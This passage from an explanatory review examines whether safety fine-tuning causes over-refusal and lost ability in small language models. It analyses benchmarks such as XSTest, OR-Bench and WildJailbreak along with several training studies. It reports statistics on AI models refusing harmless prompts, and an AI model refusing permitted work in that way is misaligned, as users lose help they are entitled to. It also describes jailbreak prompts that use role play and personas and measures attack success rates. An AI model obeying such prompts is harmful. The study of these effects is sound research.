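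Askell and colleagues presumed that the prompt confused the small models. If so, the models had trouble reading 4,600 words of unrelated conversation before a coding problem, and removing the prompt would fix this. Safety fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights, so its effects remain.

They also tried a form of training, which they called context distillation. It teaches a model to behave as if the prompt were always there:

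$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The loss is smallest when $p_\theta$ without the prompt gives the same probabilities as $p_0$ with it. This training also lowered accuracy on Lambada slightly, again with no clear dependence on size. The evidence that the harm is greater in small models therefore came from the coding tests, where the prompt itself was present.

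### "Severe" taxes below 10 billion parameters

Bai and colleagues then used RLHF to train models across the same range, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared these models with the untuned language models on seven tests: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, the easy and hard halves of ARC, and TriviaQA. The smaller models scored worse after RLHF, which Bai and colleagues describe as severe "alignment taxes". The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than before on questions given without worked examples, and about the same on questions given with them. TriviaQA was the only test on which RLHF did not help these larger models.

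Python coding followed the same pattern, although the researchers had to leave out their 3-billion-parameter code model because its RLHF training was unstable. They put the boundary between loss and gain at about 10 billion parameters, so every model that fits on a phone would lose performance.

Bai and colleagues tested how well reward models of different sizes could learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each model on comparisons of answers for both qualities. When they gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. They suggested that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. However, a reward model only scores answers, and 13 million parameters is tiny even for a small model.

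These experiments can't establish that safety training damages small models, although people often cite them for that claim. The benchmarks compared models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness with models trained for neither, so training for helpfulness alone might have lowered the small models' scores just as much. Most of the benchmarks also had fixed correct answers, so they can miss evasive, repetitive or vague replies.

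The small models were at a disadvantage for other reasons too. Bai and colleagues noted that almost all the human comparisons came from answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model had learned little about judging text written by small models. They also found smaller models harder to stabilise in general, and cut some runs short. Listing the options in a multiple-choice question, they reported, tended to help large models and hurt small ones, which can make ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size.

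The 10-billion boundary may also be out of date. Askell and colleagues pretrained their models on 400 billion tokens. Meta pretrained Llama 3, including the 8-billion-parameter version, on about 15 trillion, nearly 40 times as many. A current 3-billion-parameter model has learned far more from pretraining than a model of that size had in 2022, so nobody can work out from the older curves at what size the losses would now turn into gains.

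### Safety data for 8 and 70 billion parameters

While fine-tuning Llama 3 in 2024, Meta trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter models on many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data. For each mixture, the company measured how often the model broke the safety policy and how often it refused a harmless prompt.

The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data to become about as safe as the 70-billion one. It was also harder to make safe without making it refuse too often. Meta attributed this to the larger model being better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones, such as how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta added borderline prompts with helpful answers to the training data and used a different mixture for each model size.

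This is better evidence than the 2022 experiments on over-refusal, because Meta varied the safety data. It suggests that a smaller model makes more false refusals for the same level of safety. But the comparison covers only two sizes, both much larger than most phones can run, and Meta used internal prompts that outsiders cannot test. It also measures only refusals, so it does not show whether the 8-billion-parameter model's other answers got worse.

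### One recipe on 15 models

Training models of different sizes on the same data can produce the opposite pattern. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 pretrained models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on the same 1,800 general instructions and 200 harmful requests with refusals. They mainly wanted to test whether a short explanation before each refusal reduces over-refusal, but the versions trained without explanations also allow a useful comparison across sizes.

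The researchers used harmless prompts from two datasets. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, many containing alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and 200 harmful ones. The harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard look more suspicious. The table gives percentages for the versions without explanations, in order of size.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmful XSTest prompts answered |
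|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2 / 7 | 32 / 36 | 26 / 29 | 10 / 2 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 / 9 | 29 / 36 | 11 / 15 | 17 / 4 |
| Llama 1 | 7 / 13 | 52 / 74 | 31 / 34 | 1 / 0 |
| Llama 2 | 7 / 13 / 70 | 26 / 47 / 54 | 26 / 20 / 36 | 2 / 2 / 0 |
| Llama 3 | 8 / 70 | 57 / 67 | 21 / 28 | 2 / 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 / 70 | 47 / 71 | 22 / 33 | 1 / 0 |
| Falcon | 7 / 40 | 39 / 75 | 31 / 28 | 5 / 1 |

In every family, the larger models refused more of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts. The XSTest results mostly show the same pattern. With 250 prompts, though, a refusal rate of 26% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the small gaps may be due to chance.

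This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's result, because the two comparisons hold different things constant. Si and colleagues gave every model the same data, while Meta compared models at a similar level of safety. The larger models seem to have learned more refusal from the same data. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused more harmless prompts than the 2-billion one, but it also answered far fewer harmful ones. If Si and colleagues had added safety data until the 2-billion-parameter model was equally safe, it might have refused more harmless prompts than the 9-billion one.

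That explanation doesn't fit the Llama models as well. The versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters already gave almost no harmful answers, yet the 70-billion versions refused harmless prompts more often. The harmful prompts may have been too easy to reveal a difference in safety, or training on 200 refusals with no borderline examples may make a large model overgeneralise.

Si and colleagues' full results give little support to their claim that larger models had fewer false refusals once the training included explanations. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations, the smallest model in each family still refused the fewest OR-Bench-Hard prompts, although the margin for Gemma 2 was one point. The study also had no matched control, so the table can't show how much of the over-refusal came from the 200 safety examples at any size.

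### What released models do

A company's finished models have had far more training than this, and people use them directly. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) has the largest set of responses, with over 7 million from models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The paper describes 21 models, but its results list 22. Al Hasan and Biswas sampled at temperature 0, with each model's own chat template where it had one, and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama to label each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

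Their main test of over-refusal was OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They also used ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups, roughly half of them benign. The table shows the results most relevant to model size, as percentages. "Harmful compliance" is the share of harmful OR-Bench prompts that got an unsafe response.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | OR-Bench refusals | ToxiGen refusals | Harmful compliance |
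|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.80 | 3.32 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.17 | 2.58 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 | 0.32 | 3.43 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 29.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 15.69 |
| Llama 2 | 7 | 10.38 | 6.62 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 11.12 | 17.08 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 3.67 | 8.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.26 | 1.99 | 4.36 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.04 | 1.32 | 13.79 |
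| Gemma 2 | 9 | 7.88 | 5.47 | 0.00 |

The three Qwen 2.5 models offer the cleanest comparison of sizes, and they showed almost no difference. All refused less than 1% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, and the smallest and largest had nearly identical results on ToxiGen. Both DeepSeek models refused very little, but the larger one gave about half as many harmful answers, so size may have improved safety without changing over-refusal much.

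The 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 0.26% of harmless OR-Bench prompts, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused 3.67%. This difference may not be due to size, because the larger model comes from a later release. It also complied with more harmful prompts, so it seems to have been more permissive in general rather than better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Models of similar size differed far more. Among those with 7 to 9 billion parameters, refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts ranged from 0.04% for Mistral to 40.7% for Airavata, an Indian model. Some of Airavata's responses may have been counted as refusals even though they didn't decline the prompt, because the judge was told to count evasion as refusal and had no label for degenerate text. Airavata's reported refusal rate on XSTest was only 1.6%.

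Al Hasan and Biswas seem to have calculated their XSTest over-refusal rates by dividing by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 harmless ones, since every rate in the results table is a multiple of 1/450. If so, the true rates are 1.8 times as high. Llama 2's would be 17.6% instead of 9.8%, close to the 16% that Si and colleagues measured for the same released model with a different prompt. The order of the models would not change, and the OR-Bench and ToxiGen results don't have this problem.

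Over-refusal was measured consistently. When a second judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, relabelled the responses, the models' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99 with those from the first judge. The correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.36, so conclusions about how safe the models were are much less reliable.

### Whether size matters within a family

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's family matters more than its size, and that refusal behaviour stays stable within a family. The first claim fits their data, but the second is harder to accept. Refusals on OR-Bench fell by two thirds between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters. On ToxiGen, refusals rose from 6.6% in Llama 2 to 17.1% in Llama 3, then fell to 8.6% in Llama 3.1. The paper's discussion leaves out the Llama 3 figure, which hides the rise. The difference it found between the Llama and Qwen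 families was also not statistically significant. Developers revise their training between releases, and those revisions can affect refusals more than the model's family does.

Other comparisons have not found a reliable effect of size either. *SAGE* (2025) found no apparent trend in safety across model sizes, and attributes the differences between families to their developers' priorities. In the paper's tests, the Llama 2 family produced the fewest unsafe responses and also refused often.

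In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked models a different kind of harmless question, using opinion-survey items about values in the Middle East and North Africa. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the questions on sensitive topics, such as the acceptance of gay people, and 12.4% of the plainly benign ones. Across 17 models, the correlation between model size and the gap between these two rates was 0.17, which was not significant. With so few models, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of size.

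Very few of these results come from models small enough to run easily on a phone. Si and colleagues tested the official chat versions of Gemma 1 with a short system prompt asking for safe and helpful answers. The 2-billion-parameter version refused 52% of the harmless XSTest prompts and the 7-billion version refused 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked to explain the question before answering, the 7-billion version refused only 32%, while the 2-billion version still refused 46%. The larger model may have been better at using reasoning to avoid mistaken refusals.

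*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) provides one indirect result at 500 million parameters. It describes a way to make an untuned model safer by mixing its predictions with those of a safety-trained model, called the anchor. The researchers paired an untuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 separately with the released chat versions at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The combined system refused 98.2% of one set of harmful requests with the larger anchor and 80.2% with the smaller one. It also refused about half as many benign prompts with the larger anchor.

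So the 500-million-parameter model was worse at both tasks, which would fit the idea that very small models struggle to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But on XSTest, the two systems refused about equally often, at 40% to 42%. Although the paper attributes the difference between the anchors to the quality of their refusal training, not their size, comparing one pair of models can't separate the two effects. The experiment also doesn't show how often the 500-million-parameter model refuses on its own, because a 7-billion-parameter model helped write every answer.

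For released models of 7 billion parameters or more, size within a family is a poor predictor of how often a model will refuse harmless questions. There is too little evidence on smaller models to extend this to one with 500 million parameters.

### Why released models cannot isolate safety training

Even a clear trend with size would not show that safety training affects small models differently, because the training data may also differ by size. Meta, for example, chose a separate data mixture for each size of Llama model. If two Llama models refuse equally often, Meta may have adjusted the data until they did. Comparing the finished models would then not reveal whether safety training had a worse effect on the smaller one.

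Training data can also greatly change how often a model of a given size refuses. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to refuse harmful political prompts. The model's average rate of unsafe responses fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%. That increase is far larger than any difference between sizes in the Qwen 2.5 family, so a few choices about data could easily outweigh any effect of model size.

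Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across released models ($r = -0.03$), and describe the two as effectively independent. But when researchers varied the share of safety examples while fine-tuning 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, lower attack success rates generally came with more over-refusal (*DataRx*, 2026). A comparison of different companies' models can miss this trade-off because some companies are better at safety training, and their models do well on both measures. The near-zero correlation therefore does not show that developers can add safety training without adding refusals.

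The trade-off also depended on more than the amount of safety data. With one set of safety examples, increasing their share of the training data made the models less safe, which the researchers attributed to noise in the data. Two models with equal amounts of safety data may therefore have been trained very differently.

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) do report a trade-off across released models. In *aiXamine*, they tested more than 120 models and concluded that stronger alignment systematically increases over-refusal. One model scored 99.3 out of 100 on safety alignment and refused a third of benign queries. They tested commercial systems as well as open models and left the providers' content filters on. That is sensible for measuring what users experience, but some of the refusals could come from a filter rather than the model, and a small model running locally may have no such filter.

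Zahraei and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 that its developer published at successive stages of training. The model refused sensitive survey questions 9.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The gap between refusals of sensitive and benign questions also grew with each stage in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3.

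Each model in the family started from the same base, so differences in pretraining can't be the cause. But every stage also trains the model on things other than safety, such as following instructions or solving math problems. The increase could come from the safety examples, other training data or the training method.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison, of training a model to refuse with training it to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. The two models had the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training, so only the kind of safety training differed. OpenAI also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, and saw broadly similar patterns, but acknowledged that these models differed in architecture, data and general ability too.

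Even the controlled pair can't show the total loss in performance on ordinary questions from safety training, because both models had that training. Measuring the total loss requires a matched model without safety training at each size, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiment with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

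## Experiments on refusals that spread to harmless questions

Gupta and colleagues' experiment shows how many new refusals come from safety data and how many from fine-tuning in general. They trained the released chat versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), called 3B and 8B below. Meta had already given both models safety training, so the experiment measures the side effects of adding more.

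### Training on the prompts that fool the model

The harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of long jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in role play, a hypothetical story or an invented persona. A prompt's difficulty $h(p)$ is the share of the model's 64 answers that three safety classifiers (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) labelled harmful by majority vote:

$$h(p) = \frac{\text{number of answers to } p \text{ that at least two classifiers label harmful}}{64}$$

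Gupta and colleagues dropped prompts with $h(p) = 0$, which the model already handles and has little to learn from, and prompts with $h(p) = 1$, which have no safe answer to imitate. This left a pool of 2,388 of the 5,000 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. Almost all the dropped prompts had $h(p) = 0$. For each prompt in the pool, the researchers picked one of the model's safe answers at random and used it wherever that prompt appeared.

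The researchers also needed harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, called look-alikes here. These use the same role play and personas as the jailbreaks but make an innocent request. The model wrote four answers to each look-alike, and the researchers kept the prompt if WildGuard classified at least one answer as not a refusal. For 8B, this removed the look-alikes it refused all four times, about 9% of the total, which were perhaps the ones it most needed to learn to answer.

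From this material they built five training sets for each model:

| Training set | Contents | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The pool of harmful prompts with safe answers | Most difficult first |
| Random | The same pool | Random |
| Control | As many plain benign prompts, with the model's own answers | Random |
| Hard-Mixed | Hard, with a look-alike after every harmful prompt | Most difficult first |
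| Random-Mixed | Random, with a look-alike after every harmful prompt | Random |

Gupta and colleagues report results from halfway through each safety set. By then, a model training on Hard had seen only the more difficult half of its pool, which was 1,194 prompts for 8B and 1,244 for 3B. A model training on Random had seen a random half of the same size. The researchers chose this point after looking at the difficulty scores, because the remaining prompts were mostly easy. In the easier half of 8B's pool, 76% of the prompts had drawn a harmful answer at most 3 times in 64.

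For the tests, the models always chose the most likely token. The same three classifiers that had selected the training answers also judged whether the trained models' answers were harmful, and WildGuard alone judged refusals. A kind of harmful answer that two of the three classifiers miss would therefore pass as safe in both selection and testing.

### What safety data did to refusals

The table gives percentages. The attack success rate (ASR) and the look-alike refusals were measured on WildJailbreak prompts kept out of training. The plain benign prompts come from WildGuardMix. The mixed sets contain twice as many examples, so the right comparison for them is "Control, double length".

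| Training | 3B: ASR | 3B: look-alikes refused | 3B: plain prompts refused | 8B: ASR | 8B: look-alikes refused | 8B: plain prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Control | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Random | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Control, double length | 15.7 | 15.2 | 3.9 | 13.6 | 30.5 | 5.5 |
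| Hard-Mixed | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random-Mixed | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

Training on harmful prompts alone made both models much safer but much less useful. After training on the Hard set, the 3B model refused more than half of the plain benign prompts, which have none of the features of a jailbreak. Control training barely changed that rate, so the safety data raised it by about 51 percentage points in the 3B model and 27 in the 8B model. The increase over the control on look-alikes was 72 points in the 3B model and 51 in the 8B model.

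This is strong evidence that safety data can cause over-refusal in a 3-billion-parameter model, at least when the training set contains nothing else. The differences are too large for the choice of control data to explain. But each model was trained only once on each set, so gaps of a few points between rows may be due to chance.

### Mixing in harmless look-alikes

Adding harmless look-alikes of harmful prompts to the training data reversed much of the increase in refusals. Refusals of plain benign prompts fell to between 14% and 19%, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 2 to 6 points higher than with training on harmful prompts alone. The longer training doesn't explain the improvement, because training the control for twice as long barely changed how often it refused plain prompts.

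Even so, both models still refused about three to four times as many plain benign prompts as before any of this training. The trade-off was better for 3B than for 8B. Random-Mixed lowered 3B's ASR by 13.3 points and raised its refusals of plain prompts by 8.6 points, while it lowered 8B's ASR by only 3.6 points and raised its refusals by 12.2 points.

On the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, 8B's ASR rose from 3.2% before training to 4.4% after Random-Mixed. This contradicts Gupta and colleagues' claim that the mixed models stayed well below the starting model on all three safety tests. The evidence for mixing is stronger on ClearHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, where 3B's ASR was 8.0% before training, 16.6% after the double-length control, and at most 1.7% after either mixed set.

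Training with Hard-Mixed, which uses only the most difficult harmful prompts, resulted in an ASR on WildJailbreak about 3 points lower than with Random-Mixed in each model, but refusals of look-alikes were 14 to 19 points higher. The researchers suggest that a broader range of harmful prompts may teach finer distinctions, but they didn't test this.

They chose benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks because over-refusal is worst on such prompts. But none of their five sets mixes harmful prompts with plain benign ones, so the experiment can't show whether the resemblance matters. Other work suggests that it does. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless wording that the model has learned to associate with refusal. It compared two kinds of benign training data in Llama and Qwen models. Over-refusal remained strong with about 22,000 general instructions but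 was much lower with 248 benign prompts built around the wording of the harmful ones.

### Whether the smaller model suffered more

Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model's capacity affects how well it can tell harmless look-alikes from real jailbreaks. Their results partly fit this. The 3B model refused more look-alikes than the 8B model after each of the four kinds of safety training. It also refused more plain benign prompts after three of them, but fewer after the fourth, Random-Mixed.

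But 3B also ended up safer than 8B every time. If a model becomes safer partly by refusing more of everything, 3B may simply have done more of this. A fair comparison needs equally safe models, and the closest case is Random-Mixed, where the ASR was 6.8% for 3B and 7.9% for 8B. In that case, 3B's refusal rate was 22 points higher on the look-alikes and 3 points lower on the plain prompts. This supports the view that the smaller model has particular difficulty with look-alikes, but not that it refuses more in general.

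Size was also not the only difference between the two models:

- They come from different Llama releases, and the results of Al Hasan and Biswas show that refusals can change greatly between releases of the same size.
- Each model had its own pool of harmful prompts and imitated its own answers. The halfway point also came slightly later for 3B, because its pool was larger.
- Both had the same learning rate and LoRA settings, which may change a 3-billion-parameter model more than an 8-billion one.

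The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 50 training examples, so they could compare copies with equal attack success rates without more training. To isolate the effect of size, they would also need models from the same release and several random seeds. The experiment is good evidence that safety data caused over-refusal in each model, but weak evidence that a model's small size was the reason.

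The choice of data had a larger effect than the difference between the models. The 3B model trained on Hard-Mixed and the 8B model trained on Random had almost the same attack success rate (3.4% and 3.1%), but the 3B model refused 19.0% of plain benign prompts, while the 8B model refused 35.7%.

### What XSTest and OR-Bench count

Most other experiments on over-refusal use XSTest or OR-Bench. Both contain harmless prompts that look harmful, so a high refusal rate on either is weak evidence of how often a model refuses everyday questions.

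For XSTest, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 25 harmless questions of each of ten types. One type uses words with both an innocent and a harmful meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Other types ask for definitions of crimes, facts about violent historical events or the private details of fictional characters. They also wrote 200 harmful prompts by slightly editing the harmless ones, so a model can't score well on both sets by reacting to alarming words.

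The researchers read every answer and sorted it into one of three classes. A full refusal declines the question or only suggests something else to do. A partial refusal mixes refusing with answering, for example by warning that killing time is dangerous and then listing things to do at an airport. Any other response counts as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant, so a model could answer all 250 questions incorrectly and still get a perfect score.

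Counting partial refusals can raise the measured over-refusal rate considerably. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%, so its rate is about 60% if partial refusals count and 38% if they don't. Removing the system prompt lowered full refusals to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. Adding a safety prompt to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model raised its combined rate of full and partial refusals from 1.6% to 18.8% without any training.

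OR-Bench is far larger because language models wrote it. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had one model invent harmful requests in ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and rewrite each as five prompts that sound risky but should be safe to answer. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was harmless. The researchers estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass this check are still harmful. A model that refuses 1% or 2% of the full set of 80,000 may therefore be right to refuse many of those prompts.

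They counted refusals on the full set by searching for typical phrases, which would miss an evasive answer without an apology. For a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts, they used GPT-4 as the judge. At least three leading models had refused each prompt in this subset, so refusal rates on it are high by design, especially for the models used to select it. Another 600 prompts are harmful and serve to identify models that answer everything.

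Across 32 released models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation, but they used the full set and different models. Cui and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size. On the hard subset, refusals rose from 87% to 96% between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models but fell from 69% to 38% between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models.

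### A few hundred safety examples

Gupta and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone in the Hard and Random sets. Developers rarely do this, and more often add some safety examples to a large set of general instructions. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how many safety examples a model needs. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests, each with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5, to 20,000 instructions from Alpaca. They used LoRA to train the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the original LLaMA and a 7-billion-parameter Falcon, all pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

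The comparison model was trained on only the Alpaca instructions. It is close to a matched control, although its training set was up to 9% smaller. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained this way gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the total, was enough to make the answers substantially less harmful.

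With up to 2,000 safety examples added, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of its starting value on BoolQ, 0.6 on OpenBookQA and 0.4 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. ChatGPT also compared answers to 300 general instructions from AlpacaEval with answers from an older OpenAI model. It chose the answer from the model without safety data 30% of the time and answers from the versions with safety data 31% to 34% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

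The damage appeared on XSTest, where the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave an exaggerated safety response to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of the test. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 14 points, but the rate generally rose with the number of safety examples. The model over-refused even though more than nine tenths of its training data were ordinary instructions. The researchers suspected that the data had too few examples resembling the XSTest questions, a gap that look-alikes are meant to fill.

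The form of the safety examples also mattered. Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", were more likely to obey harmful instructions than models whose examples were phrased as instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house". A model that gives unsafe answers may therefore need safety examples in a different form rather than more of the same kind.

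Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns in the 13-billion-parameter model but did not study how the required amount of safety data changes with model size. They trained no model smaller than 7 billion parameters, so their reassuring benchmark results may not apply to a model that fits easily on a phone.

### The same recipe at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters

Two later papers used versions of this recipe on smaller models. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They trained each on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe replies from GPT-4o. The table shows the results as percentages. OKTest and PHTest are two more sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

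| Test | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: harmless prompts refused | 27 | 34 | 21 |
| OR-Bench: harmless prompts refused | 28 | 66 | 41 |
| OKTest: harmless prompts refused | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| PHTest: harmless prompts refused | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Harmful prompts with an unsafe answer | 28 | 5 | 7 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model refused less often than the larger Qwen on XSTest and OR-Bench, but more often on OKTest and PHTest. It was also far less safe, so the table doesn't show that the small model has an easier trade-off.

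Lu and colleagues also tracked the probability that the 1.5-billion-parameter model assigned to a list of refusal phrases. During training, this probability rose even for ordinary Alpaca instructions, reaching about 10% for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. The list includes "No," which can also begin a good answer, so 10% is not a refusal rate. The increase still suggests that training can make the model more likely to refuse prompts with nothing alarming in them.

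Adding the 250 harmless XSTest questions to the training data helped less than the results of Gupta and colleagues might suggest. On OR-Bench, refusals fell from 66% to 47% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, stayed at 41% in Llama and rose from 28% to 31% in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. XSTest scores improved in all three models, but they had trained on those questions. Gupta and colleagues used one harmless look-alike for every harmful prompt, while this mixture had one for every four and used short questions instead of long role-play prompts.

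*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives a better comparison of sizes. Kim and Kim trained pretrained models from four families on 1,024 Alpaca instructions and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at lower precision. To find out which part of a safe answer causes over-refusal, they made three versions of every answer. One had only a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", another had only the reasons for refusing, and the last had both.

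For the three model families trained at more than one size, the table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest and OKTest prompts that each model refused. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model classified the answers, counting partial refusals and overcautious replies as refusals.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Statement and reasons | Statement only | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 / 9 | 51 / 52 | 58 / 46 | 31 / 32 |
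| Qwen 2.5 | 3 / 7 / 72 | 52 / 53 / 51 | 60 / 58 / 43 | 31 / 29 / 24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 / 70 | 60 / 48 | 54 / 60 | 35 / 29 |

With the full answers, the Gemma and Qwen models refused almost equally often at every size, from 2 to 72 billion parameters. They were also about equally safe, since each complied with at most 5% of the prompts in two test sets of harmful prompts. This comparison, which the Llama experiment lacks, shows no extra over-refusal in the smaller models. The harmful prompts were fairly easy, though, and a harder set might reveal differences in safety.

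After statement-only training, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma refused 12 points more than the 9-billion one, and the two smaller Qwen models refused at least 15 points more than the largest. The Llama models showed the opposite pattern. Whether small models are more vulnerable may depend on the kind of answer they learn to imitate.

Compared with keeping the full answers, removing the refusal statement cut over-refusal by about 20 points in both the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen. It also made both models somewhat less safe. Compliance with the prompts in MaliciousInstruct, one of the two harmful test sets, rose from 5% to 10% in Gemma and from 2% to 7% in Qwen.

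The effect of adding more safety data also depended on the form of the answers. When Kim and Kim increased the safety examples from 256 to 2,048, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 54% to 82% if the training answers contained only refusal statements, but stayed at about 35% if they contained only reasons. The finding that too many safety examples cause over-refusal may therefore apply mainly to training data full of stock refusals.

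Neither paper reports the same models trained on Alpaca alone, so the tables can't show how much over-refusal the safety examples caused. The two papers' percentages also aren't comparable. Lu and colleagues detected refusals by their wording, which probably misses many that Kim and Kim's judge would count, and safety examples made up 5% of their training data, compared with 20% of Kim and Kim's.

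### The answers that are not refusals

A refusal rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers a model still gives. After Hard training, 3B complied with 45% of plain benign prompts, but those answers could have been as good as before, vaguer, wrong or full of repeated text. Gupta and colleagues didn't measure quality or coherence. Their models imitated their own earlier answers, so training may have done little damage to the remaining answers, but the results can't confirm this.

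Where researchers did measure ability, average scores sometimes hid large changes on individual tests. Kim and Kim compared their three kinds of safety answer on six standard tests and described the differences as negligible. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 61% with statements alone and 59% with reasons alone, but on GSM8K's mathematics problems it scored 82% and 69%. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral did better on GSM8K with reasons alone, so the effect has no consistent direction. A developer who switches to reasons to reduce refusals should still check the tasks that users care about.

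Fewer refusals can also come with worse answers. Lu and colleagues proposed a method called DCR, which adds a stage before safety training to push the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless-looking prompts apart. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, DCR cut refusals on OR-Bench from 66% to 29% and left safety almost unchanged. But GPT-4o-mini rated the DCR model's answers to general instructions better than those of the model with ordinary safety training only 46% of the time. The result was the same for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen showed no such loss. Its answers were rated better 52% of the time, and its refusals on OR-Bench fell from 28% to 17%.

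## Reports of small models that collapsed after safety training

Gupta and colleagues counted refusals but did not check whether the remaining answers were still well written. A few other reports describe models whose output broke down after safety training. In the most detailed, *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), Zhang trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a method called constitutional AI. The model became safer, but it ended some answers with repeated goodbyes.

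### How constitutional AI works

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a method for training a harmless model without asking people to label harmful answers. People write a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model applies them.

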